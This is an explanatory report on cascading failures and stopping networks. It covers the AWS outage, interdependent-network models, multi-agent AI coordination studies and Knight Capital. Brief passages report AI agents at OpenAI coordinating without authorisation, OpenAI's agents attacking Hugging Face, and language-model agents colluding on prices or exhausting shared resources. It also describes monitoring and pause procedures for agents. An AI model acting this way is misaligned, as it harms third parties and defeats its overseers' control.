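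One of the three publishing programs was running unusually late and replaced a newer plan with an old one, because it had checked that its plan was current only before it started. Another program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the database in that region. This also left all three programs unable to publish a correct plan, so engineers had to step in. The backups had helped cause the failure, because a single program would have had no other to conflict with.

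The database became unreachable at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored its addresses by 2:25 am. But customers still could not start new virtual servers. The program that manages the physical machines holds a short-term claim, called a lease, on each one and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on the database, so many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

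AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart the management programs, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am all the leases were back.

Because of the backlog, new servers started before their network settings had reached them, so they failed automatic health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The system took working capacity out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which led to more removals. Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 am. AWS gives 2:20 pm as the end of the event, nearly 12 hours after the database's addresses were back, and one service took until the next morning to recover fully.

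Health checks and retries normally help a network recover from small faults. In this case they added work when the network could least handle it. A test that disables one server would probably not have revealed the problem, because the overload appeared only when very many machines needed new leases at once.

### Networks that depend on each other

AWS's server management depended on its database. Some networks depend on each other, as when power stations need computers to control them and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues calculated how much this mutual dependence reduces the damage the networks can survive (*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010).

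In the model, each power station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also works only while it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. If a storm destroys some stations, their computers stop, and so do any stations cut off from the largest group. The computers of those stations then stop too, which breaks up the communication network and disables more stations. The cascade continues until the surviving stations and computers are connected in both networks.

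If each unit has *k* links on average, a single random network keeps a large working group as long as more than

1/*k*

of its units survive the initial damage. For two interdependent random networks, the surviving share must be more than

2.4554/*k*

With four links per unit, this is 25% for a single network and about 61% for the pair. The table shows what the equations predict for very large networks.

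| Destroyed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | almost none |

After modest damage, the pair performs nearly as well as the single network, so its performance gives little warning of the collapse between 38% and 39%. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs, which hold a single network together when units fail at random, are much less useful in an interdependent pair. A hub in a pair may depend on a poorly connected unit in the other network and stop working when that unit does.

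Engineers dispute how far such models apply to real infrastructure. The model counts a power station as failed whenever it loses contact with the main group, but some stations can supply a local area alone, and many communication sites have batteries. If every mobile phone mast has a battery that lasts eight hours, a one-hour power cut doesn't spread to the phone network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks in which only some units depend on the other network. If few enough do, the collapse is gradual instead of sudden.

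A more serious objection is that connections do not determine where electricity flows. In Ohio, each lost line changed the load on lines throughout the area, including some not directly connected to it. In 2017 the engineers Mert Korkali, Paul Hines and colleagues compared simple models of connections with more realistic simulations of a grid and its communication system. In all but the most extreme simulations, closer links between the grid and the communication system made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to contain a cascade. The failed alarms in 2003 support this, since FirstEnergy's operators needed more information from their computers rather than independence from them.

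A general model also doesn't show which parts of a particular network to protect. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, cites a finding by Yang, Nishikawa and Motter that large cascades in the North American power grid depend on a small set of vulnerable parts. The 61% figure is therefore no guide for a real operator. A better approach is to list what each unit needs from the other network and measure how long the unit can work without each item.

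### Separate failure domains

A failure domain is a part of the network that a single fault can disable. The delivery company could divide its fleet among four areas, each with its own route-planning servers, so that a fault in one area stops about 250 robots instead of 1,000.

Dividing a fleet into separate areas requires more equipment. A fleet that runs on four servers needs five in total if it shares one spare. If it is split into four areas, each with one server and its own spare, it needs eight, or 60% more. Robots also wait much longer for a supervisor when each district has its own queue than when the whole city shares one, and robots that cross a boundary need a handover between two systems.

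The 2003 blackout largely spared Quebec, which has its own grid and exchanges power with its neighbours through direct-current links. Operators set the flow on such a link, so it does not automatically take up the load of a failed line. The converter stations at each end are expensive, which is one reason most neighbouring grids connect through ordinary lines.

AWS divides its service into regions for the same purpose. During the October outage, customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, although they took longer to synchronise with the ones in Virginia. But some dependencies crossed regional boundaries. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not log in with certain credentials in any region, because a defect made every region query a system in Virginia.

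The customer support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system that held account details then gave it invalid answers, which locked legitimate users out. The centre's designers had prepared for missing answers from that system but not for invalid ones.

InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate about whether customers should spread their work across several regions or leave the public cloud. A customer who keeps a full second copy running pays for a second set of servers and must reconcile the data when the copies disagree. This may be worthwhile for a hospital's records, but a small shop may prefer to close for a day.

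### Staged updates and commands

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few units first. Suppose the delivery company thinks there is a 1% chance that a security update will disable every robot that receives it. If all 1,000 robots receive it at once, the expected loss is ten robots. If 100 receive it first and the company waits an hour before updating the rest, the expected loss is one.

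The other 900 robots go without the new protection for that hour. Staging is therefore worthwhile unless attackers are likely to disable more than about nine of them during it. For most updates, an hour's delay does little harm. But it could be too long against an attack as fast as Slammer, so the company has to be able to skip the stages in an emergency. Staff under pressure may, however, declare emergencies too often.

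CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost immediately, so even a small first group would have revealed the fault. Staging is less reliable for faults that are rare or slow to appear. If an update disables 1% of the robots that receive it, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will fail. A first group from the flattest district would also not reveal a fault that affects braking on hills. During an update, the fleet runs two versions that have to work together, so engineers also need to test that combination.

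Companies often take these precautions with new software but not with configuration files, as happened at CrowdStrike, or with direct orders. If Baidu's engineers did order cars to stop, sending the order to one car first would have prevented most of the harm. An order to close a street to robots can hardly wait an hour, but it needs to reach only the robots nearby. The control plane could therefore require extra approval for any order that affects more than, say, 50 robots at once. This would delay a justified order to the whole fleet, so the company would need a separate rule for emergency stops.

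### Limits on retries and automatic repairs

Retries multiply when each program in a chain makes its own. Suppose a robot's app contacts a dispatch program, which contacts a map program, which contacts a database. If the app, the dispatch program and the map program each make up to three attempts, one customer request can become 27 requests to a database that is already failing. If only the app retries, the database receives at most three.

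Programs can also double the waiting time after each failed attempt and add a random delay, so that 1,000 robots do not all try again in the same second. But some robots are then still waiting after the service has recovered. A robot that waits one minute, then two, four and eight could stand idle for nearly eight minutes after the repair.

The receiving system needs its own limit because some senders may not wait. During the outage, AWS delayed background work so that requests people were waiting on could go first. It now plans to adjust how much new work some of its systems accept based on queue length. Turning requests away early rejects some that the system could have handled, but it keeps the system from spending all its time on requests that have already expired.

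Automatic repairs need a limit too. A load balancer spreads traffic across servers and can remove capacity when health checks fail. AWS is adding what it calls velocity control, which restricts how much it can remove. Suppose the delivery company's software needs a supervisor's approval to take more than 5% of the robots out of service in any ten minutes. If a faulty sensor test flags the whole fleet as unsafe, 950 robots are still working when the supervisor gets the alert. But the limit also keeps robots on the streets for longer when they really are dangerous.

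### Local operation when the control plane is lost

Units that can work without the centre for a time keep a central fault from bringing down the whole network. During the outage, AWS customers could not start new virtual servers, but those already running kept running throughout because they did not depend on the systems that create and configure servers.

The delivery company could store each day's orders, maps and speed limits on the robots. A robot that lost contact with headquarters would use them to finish its current delivery and then park in a safe place. Headquarters could still plan routes and set limits for the whole fleet, because those tasks can wait an hour. Each robot would have to decide for itself when to leave a crossing, because a robot that loses contact halfway across cannot wait in the road.

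Chinese regulators are moving towards this kind of requirement for cars. According to 数智研究社, a mandatory national standard that reached its final draft in June 2026 requires automated driving systems to control the car themselves when communications are unreliable or remote assistance fails. Stopping in place may be a reasonable fallback state for a single car on a quiet street, but 100 cars stopped on busy roads block traffic and make it harder for help to reach them.

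Local operation requires spending on computing and sensors for every unit, and it weakens coordination. A robot without contact receives no update when a street closes or another robot collects the parcel. Headquarters also can't recall it if its stored instructions turn out to be dangerous. Letting a robot work alone for longer makes short interruptions less disruptive to deliveries, but its information goes further out of date. A time limit that depends on the task can balance these effects. A robot carrying groceries might park after half an hour, while one carrying urgent medicine might continue to its destination.

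A fallback that suits one robot can cause an overload when the whole fleet uses it. If all 1,000 robots return to charging stations with room for 100, they will block the streets outside. When contact returns, they may all request new instructions at once and cause the kind of overload that kept AWS down. The robots therefore need different parking places and random delays before they reconnect, so some will remain out of service longer than necessary.

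People also have to test local operation before they need it. The company could disconnect one district from headquarters for an hour each month while its supervisor watches. Deliveries there would slow down for that hour, but the company would learn whether 100 robots could park and reconnect safely before it depended on all 1,000 doing so.

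## Central and distributed coordination in groups of AI agents

Robots that lose contact with headquarters may still be within radio range of each other, so they could decide among themselves which one crosses a narrow bridge first. AI agents that write reports or software together can also coordinate directly, or they can take direction from a coordinator, or work separately and combine their results at the end. Researchers have compared these arrangements on the same tasks, mostly in groups of fewer than ten agents.

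### Five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of arranging agents. This team is different from the one that measured shared errors in language models. Suppose the delivery company asks a group of agents whether to expand into a neighbouring city, and the agents must study local rules, likely demand and competitors. In the table, *n* is the number of agents that do this work, excluding any orchestrator.

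| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who checks the work | Results to read per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent sees everything | The agent itself | 0 |
| Independent | Each agent sees only its own work | Nobody; a program joins the answers together | 0 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator sees every result, each worker only its own part | The orchestrator | *n* |
| Decentralised | Every agent sees every result | The agents, in a debate | *n*(*n* − 1) |
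| Hybrid | As in a centralised group, but workers also exchange some results | The orchestrator and, in part, other workers | *n*, plus the exchanges |

With four agents, an orchestrator reads four results per round, while four debating agents read 12 in total. With 100 agents, the orchestrator reads 100 results and the debaters read 9,900. Each debater therefore reads 99 results, almost as many as the orchestrator in a centralised group.

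Unlike the voting panels described earlier, the independent arrangement uses a program that joins the agents' answers without comparing them or counting votes, so a mistake by one agent goes straight into the final answer.

### Divisible and sequential work

Kim and colleagues gave all five arrangements the same instructions, tools and computing budget. They used nine models from three families (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One Anthropic model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Secondary accounts often cite an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations and only the first four benchmarks.

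The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative difference from that rate for two kinds of group. For example, single agents succeeded on 34.9% of the financial tasks and centralised groups on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
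| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |

The largest gain was 80.8%, on financial analysis, and the largest loss was 70.0%, by independent groups on the Minecraft tasks. The average change across all benchmarks and group arrangements was −0.3%. Decentralised groups gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks, where a central coordinator made almost no difference.

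Financial analysis suited groups of agents because its parts do not depend on each other. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the likely effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and ran out of budget before it had covered them all in depth.

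In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved six blocks into place and crafted it. In a centralised group, one agent looked up the recipe, another handled the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. Tomašev and colleagues' rule of dividing a task until each part can be checked could therefore do harm when every step depends on the one before.

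Groups also used up their budget faster. Kim and colleagues limited every configuration to an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A single agent took about seven turns per task, which allowed roughly 670 tokens per turn. A centralised group took 28 turns, with 170 tokens per turn, and a hybrid group took 44, with 110 tokens per turn.

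The equal budgets do not seem to have covered all the text that the agents processed. Over the first four benchmarks, centralised groups succeeded almost as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. That can't happen if both used the same total number of tokens. A company that pays for every token would therefore pay more for groups than the equal budgets suggest.

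Xin Liu, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that companies should invest in both single agents and groups, because groups remain useful for work that divides naturally.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks and 17.2 times that rate would exceed 900%.

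The study has a separate measure for failed tasks, which it calls task-level error amplification:

task-level amplification = group's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent groups failed at 63.0% of tasks, so their ratio is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues give the usual range as 1.1 to 1.3.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. A trace is the record of everything the agents did on the way to an answer, and the factor uses the trace's tokens to estimate how much extra work the agents did because of failures between them. A group can do a lot of extra work and still finish with a correct answer, or make one small mistake that makes the answer wrong.

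The trace-level factor is hard to interpret for independent groups. Kim and colleagues count coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, separately and find none in independent groups, because their agents do not coordinate at all. They attribute these groups' factor of 17.2 to individual mistakes that nobody catches. After they controlled for other measures, the factor alone did not clearly predict group performance, although amplified errors seemed to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already handled well. The average success rates printed beside the factors match the averages for the first four benchmarks, not for all six, so the factors may describe only those four.

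The rates of specific mistakes support a central check more directly. Agents in independent groups overlooked something they had established earlier in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised groups, and contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases, compared with 9.1%. Debate also reduced these mistakes, but somewhat less. Coordination failures rose from 1.8% in centralised groups to 12.4% in hybrid groups, which combine a central coordinator with direct messages between agents.

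A good central check does not seem to require the most capable orchestrator. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks, and in all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The delivery company might therefore do better to spend its money on the agents that study the new city than on the one that combines their reports.

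### The 45% threshold

Groups have less to gain when a single agent already does well. If one agent solves 90% of tasks, even a perfect group can solve only another 10%, while it still pays the full price of coordination. Kim and colleagues tried to find the point at which the gain disappears. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above this, more agents are likely to reduce performance.

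The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The averages still show exceptions. Single agents solved 62.9% of the office tasks, well above the threshold, but decentralised groups did slightly better. Single agents solved only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, and groups with a central coordinator did much worse.

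The exact position of the threshold is also uncertain. The first number in the formula could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it.

Tasks from the same benchmark also resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 unrelated tests would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically reliable. They count another term, which remained reliable, as confirmation, but it indicates only that performance is better on tasks where single agents do better. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

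The full model accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the many measurements of messages, repeated work and errors add little to the prediction. The full model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their success rates. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone and 20% for guessing.

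The groups were also small. The main comparisons had at most four agents, and a few extra runs went up to nine. In those runs, an older Google model did best with seven agents and worse with more. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula in which the number of turns roughly triples when a group grows from four agents to eight. It predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn from the 4,800-token budget. That is too little for useful reasoning, but the estimate depends on larger groups communicating in the same way and on the same budget.

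### A shared store in place of a coordinator

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system from Meta and Harvard in which agents communicate through a shared store instead of sending each other messages. The system has no orchestrator or assigned roles. Agents put finished pieces of work into the store and look there for anything useful. The idea goes back to the "blackboard" systems of early AI research, in which separate programs wrote to a common workspace.

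An agent can publish a message to the store, search for messages by subject, or open a message whose address it knows. Each message describes a piece of work, its result and the earlier messages it builds on. The store never edits or deletes a message, and it rejects any that cites something nonexistent or does not explain what each cited message contributed.

A search returns a fixed number of messages, however many the store contains. If it returns five messages of about 1,000 tokens each, an agent reads about 5,000 tokens per search whether the group has eight agents or 128. In a debate among 128 agents, each agent would have to read about 127,000 tokens per round if the others' results were equally long.

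The store ranks the matching messages by

score = citation weight + relevance

Relevance depends on how well the words match the search, and the best match gets a value of 1. The citation weight starts at 0 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 each time another message cites the work. It also shrinks gradually, so messages that agents stop using sink in the ranking.

Suppose each citation moves a message's weight a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, and ignore the shrinking. An agent searches for why robots keep stopping on the east bridge. One message has a relevance of 0.9 and no citations, so it scores 0.9. Another has a relevance of 0.5 and three citations, which give it a weight of 0.49 (1 − 0.8³). Its relevance and weight add up to 0.99, so it appears first. Citations here play part of the role that prices play in Hayek's argument, because an agent can learn from them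 what others have found useful without anyone having to compile a report.

Citations were a fairly good guide to quality. In the web research tests, 85% of the most-cited fifth of messages contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 29% of the least-cited fifth. When Qi and colleagues removed citations from the ranking, eight agents solved 40.8% of the tasks instead of 60.0%.

Researchers compared ScaleMAS with independent agents, agents that debate, agents under a central coordinator, and a system in which every agent reads one growing shared text. Most runs used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. As ScaleMAS grew from one agent to 16, its success rate rose from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 24.0% to 56.0% on one set of mathematical proofs. On software repairs, its success rate stopped rising after eight agents. With more agents, debate's success rate on web research stayed between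 28% and 32%, while its token use rose almost ninefold.

Part of the improvement came from keeping notes rather than from coordination. Four agents working independently solved 38.0% of the web research tasks. Giving each agent a private notebook raised this to 46.8%, and letting the agents read each other's messages raised it to 55.1%. Private notebooks alone therefore produced about half of the total gain.

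Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 agents, but only with the small model and on two kinds of task. On the proofs, success improved little beyond 16 agents and levelled off just below 60%. On the second task, finding 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals, success rose with every doubling of the number of agents, reaching 50.9% at 128.

The scoring of that second task favours groups that report many pairs. A contradiction counts as found if a reported pair of passages includes the altered one, and wrong reports carry no penalty. With 160 passages, a list of 80 pairs covering every passage once would score 100%. The debate and the shared text never exceeded 7% under the same rule, so the store must have made a real difference. However, its score of 50.9% is a poor guide to how reliable the reports were.

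ScaleMAS also performed well when agents dropped out midway. In one test, each agent had a fixed probability of missing each step. When agents missed four steps in five on average, a group of eight still solved 22.0% of the proofs, compared with 49.0% when all were present and 2.0% for a single agent that kept dropping out. The system with a central coordinator lost more than half of its score when agents missed only one step in five, because the coordinator could drop out too. These tests used at most eight agents, so they do not show how well a group of 128 would handle dropouts.

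In another test, one agent failed permanently and published nothing, and the group did about as well as its healthy members would have done without it. An agent that published convincing false results would be more dangerous, because the others might cite those results and move them up the ranking. The danger would be greater if the other agents ran on the same model and were prone to the same mistake.

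ScaleMAS removes the agent that hands out the work, but every agent still depends on the central store, so a fault there could stop all 128 agents at once. The company that runs the store also decides what counts as a valid message and how to rank the results.

### How far the results agree

Kim and colleagues divided one small budget among the members of a group. Qi and colleagues let token use grow with the group, to about 20 million tokens per web research task for eight agents with the small model. They compared groups that used similar numbers of tokens, but did not test a single agent with a whole group's budget. A company can therefore conclude from their work that many agents work better with a shared store than in a debate, but not that many agents are better than one that works for longer.

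Their results with other systems support some of Kim and colleagues' findings. Debate and shared text brought small or negative returns as groups grew, both with the small model and with Claude-5-Sonnet, which is newer than any model in the study of five arrangements. With the shared store, however, eight Claude agents found 57.5% of the planted contradictions in a harder version of that task, while a single agent found 10.6%. The limit of a few agents therefore seems to come largely from how much each agent has to read, which designers can change.

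Other work gives reasons for caution about groups without a coordinator. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work. The Stack's *Multi-agent teams might not be better than a single good model* reports that researchers at Apple and Stanford reached a similar conclusion about agents left to organise themselves.

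Using more capable models may not be enough to make agents cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and had instructions to help. The more capable models did not reliably cooperate more. Even a company that owns all its agents and gives them the same goal therefore has to test whether they pass on what the others need.

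### Agents that belong to different organisations

Agents that all belong to one owner can still coordinate in ways the owner doesn't intend. In July 2026, many AI agents being tested at OpenAI coordinated with each other without authorisation. But a single owner can at least inspect and correct every agent in the group, which no member of a federation can do.

A company can lose the power to govern every agent in its system without choosing to. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes once those customers send their own agents. A delivery company, for example, may believe it governs every agent in its ordering system while half its orders come from programs it has never tested.

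Misunderstandings also become more likely when agents belong to different companies. Inside one company, engineers can replace free text with a fixed form, so that an agent stops and asks when a field is empty. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most effective precautions. Companies that share a form must also agree on what each field means, because their agents can interpret the same field differently. If a restaurant's agent enters 7 pm as the deadline for leaving the kitchen and the delivery agent reads it as the time of arrival, both will record the order as correct, but the customer's dinner will be late.

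*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations that independently developed agents will meet, so agents need to work out how to communicate as they go. A strict format with agreed meanings can still work for a payment or a promised delivery time, while two companies' agents dealing with an unexpected road closure may need ordinary language. But the more freely the agents talk, the harder it is for either company to check what they agreed.

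Each company also keeps its own logs, so neither may be able to reconstruct the whole exchange after a failed delivery. Reid and colleagues note that neither company can undo a binding commitment alone. It has to rely on the other company's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which are far slower than the agents.

A shared store such as ScaleMAS would need different rules if the agents had several owners. It hides who wrote each message, which does little harm when all the agents have the same owner. Otherwise, an agent couldn't tell whether a claim about demand in the next city came from a partner or a competitor. A company could also publish many messages that cite its own work. In the earlier example, where each citation moves a work's weight a fifth of the remaining way to 1, ten such messages would raise it to about 0.89. The operator would have to record identities and limit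 how much one owner's citations count.

Some failures happen without any misunderstanding. Suppose the delivery company and its competitor share charging stations, and each tells its agents to keep its robots fully charged. Every agent reserves places early in case none are left later, so the stations fill up with half-charged robots and both fleets slow down. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, although a sustainable strategy was available.

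When two companies' fleets share charging stations, a company that restrains its own agents may lose places to the other. The operator of the stations can set quotas for both fleets, raise prices at busy times or pause new reservations. Neither company can impose these measures on the other, so they have to come from an agreement between the companies or from whoever runs the shared system.

Harmful coordination can also benefit the companies that own the agents. Pricing algorithms can learn that a competitor will match any price cut and that both earn more if neither makes one. According to research cited by Reid and colleagues, margins at German petrol stations rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Those algorithms were not language models, but language models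 have shown the same behaviour in simulations.

When sellers' AI agents raise prices together, customers pay more, so each seller has little reason to look for the problem in its own agents. The operator of a marketplace can compare prices across all the sellers and suspend agents whose prices rise together, but it can see only what the agents do in its marketplace. It needs the sellers' consent to examine the agents' instructions or the reasoning behind a price, and it can make that consent a condition of taking part.

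## Stopping a network and taking back control

The operator of a marketplace can suspend agents that raise prices together, but they keep trading until the suspension takes effect. Stopping any network takes time in four steps. A person or program has to detect the problem, someone has to decide to stop, the order has to reach the machines, and the machines have to carry it out. If damage builds up at a steady rate,

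loss ≈ damage per minute × (minutes to detect + decide + transmit + carry out)

### The time budget of a stop

Suppose a faulty update makes the delivery robots ignore crossing lights, and the resulting accidents cost the company $1,000 a minute.

| Step | Minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor notices robots crossing on red | 12 | $12,000 |
| She telephones the director, who asks for details before agreeing to a stop | 15 | $15,000 |
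| Headquarters sends the order | 1 | $1,000 |
| The robots clear the road and stop | 2 | $2,000 |

A faster radio link could save at most $1,000. If the supervisor could order the stop herself and took three minutes to decide, the company would save $12,000.

Delay costs more when the damage spreads. If the cost starts at $1,000 a minute and doubles every ten minutes, a half-hour delay costs about $101,000, more than half of it in the last ten minutes.

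On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains how. Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. The new code responded to a marker on certain orders that had once activated an old program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the marker still started the old program. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without retesting the program, so it kept buying and selling after it had filled each order, and Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

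Knight could have caught the fault before it cost anything. From 8:01 am, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, so Knight probably spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do.

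Knight's monitoring screen could not stop the orders and did not show the firm's limits. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded it. Its positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted within about a second.

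Staff made the losses worse when they tried to fix the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then started the old program on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a common remedy, but it is safe only if that version still works with the rest of the system.

The SEC found that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One possible rule is to stop before finding the cause if

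chance the alarm is real × damage per minute × minutes needed to check > chance it is false × cost of a needless stop

Suppose checking an alarm takes ten minutes. If the alarm was real, the delay would cost about $100 million at Knight's rate of loss. Even if a needless disconnection cost $5 million, stopping before checking would be worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeded about 5%. The delivery fleet has $10,000 at risk in ten minutes and a needless stop costs $5,000, so stopping first would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded a third.

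OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up worrying activity by AI agents in training or testing. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default prevents the agents from continuing during a long, inconclusive investigation. But the two periods add up to an hour, in which Knight would have lost over $600 million at its average rate of loss.

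Detection can also take far longer than the target. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

### What a machine does when it stops

A stop order must also specify a fallback state, and no single state is safe everywhere. Halting in place is the simplest because the machine needs no map and little power. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on supervising automated industrial plants, recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. That applies to a delivery robot on a wide pavement but not to one on a railway crossing, and the stopped taxis in Wuhan blocked main roads. Halting can also be wrong for software, since an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may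 leave some customers in neither database.

Moving to a safe place avoids blocking the road, but it requires working sensors and an accurate position estimate. If a fault puts a robot's estimated position ten metres east of its true one, an order to pull in at the kerb could send it into traffic. The robot should halt where it is, unless it is already in the road.

Continuing to follow the last instructions keeps a short interruption from disrupting deliveries, as long as those instructions remain valid. Knight's old program kept trading on instructions that were no longer valid. Another part of the firm's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program.

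Handing control to a person suits unusual problems that can wait. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over at a moment's notice has no time to do this. For faults that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. She says engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

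A robot can combine these states by finishing its crossing, pulling in if it knows where it is, and then calling a supervisor. Engineers have to test every change between states, because a robot that fails partway through a change may end up in neither state.

### Who can stop the network

If the director is the only person who can stop the fleet, it may keep running while she is on a plane. Suppose the company can reach any one authorised person within a minute 80% of the time, and each of them orders a needless stop once in ten years. With one authorised person, one request in five for a stop gets no answer within a minute. With three, less than 1% of requests go unanswered, and the company should expect three needless stops a decade. With ten, somebody almost always answers, but that improves on three people by less than one percentage point, and the company should expect a needless stop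 every year.

These figures assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. A power cut that disables the mobile network could make all ten unreachable. Each extra person also gives an attacker another account to steal or another employee to bribe.

The company can reduce this risk by limiting how much each person can stop. A supervisor might halt the 100 robots in her own district without asking, while only the director or one of two deputies could stop every robot in the city. Restarting can require more approval than stopping, because waiting a few more minutes at the kerb usually does less harm than returning to the road too soon.

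Governments with nuclear weapons face a harder version of this choice. War on the Rocks summarises what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. If only the president can give the order, an enemy who kills the president might prevent retaliation. Letting many officers launch makes retaliation more certain, but also makes it more likely that one of them will launch by mistake or without permission.

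One response is predelegation, as when Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance. According to a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, predelegation requires political leaders to authorise military action without knowing exactly when or how commanders will carry it out. The chapter extends the argument to cyber war, where defenders may also have to act faster than leaders can decide.

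The fleet's deputies need to know what a stop does before they have to order one, because authority alone does not make someone a useful substitute. In 1981 Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, pointed out that most of the president's possible successors knew almost nothing about nuclear command.

Some states may keep control tight in peacetime and loosen it in a crisis. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on nuclear command in regional powers, warns that such changes affect the risk of deliberate, accidental and unauthorised nuclear use. Arceneaux argues that delegating to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so these arguments rely more on reasoning and the history of crises than on counts of failures.

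Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, suggests reducing the time pressure itself. The United States has prepared to respond during an attack, before it loses most of its forces, which leaves very little time to decide. He argues that an option to respond later would make everyone safer. Such an option helps only if enough weapons, and someone with authority to use them, survive the attack.

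Operators of a robot fleet can use a pause in a similar way, parking the robots quickly and waiting to erase their software until engineers know what went wrong. A needless pause also does far less harm than a needless nuclear launch, so a delivery company can safely give more people the power to stop its robots than a state can give the power to launch its missiles. Hospitals and power grids are different because stopping them can kill people.

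### Recovery without the failed network

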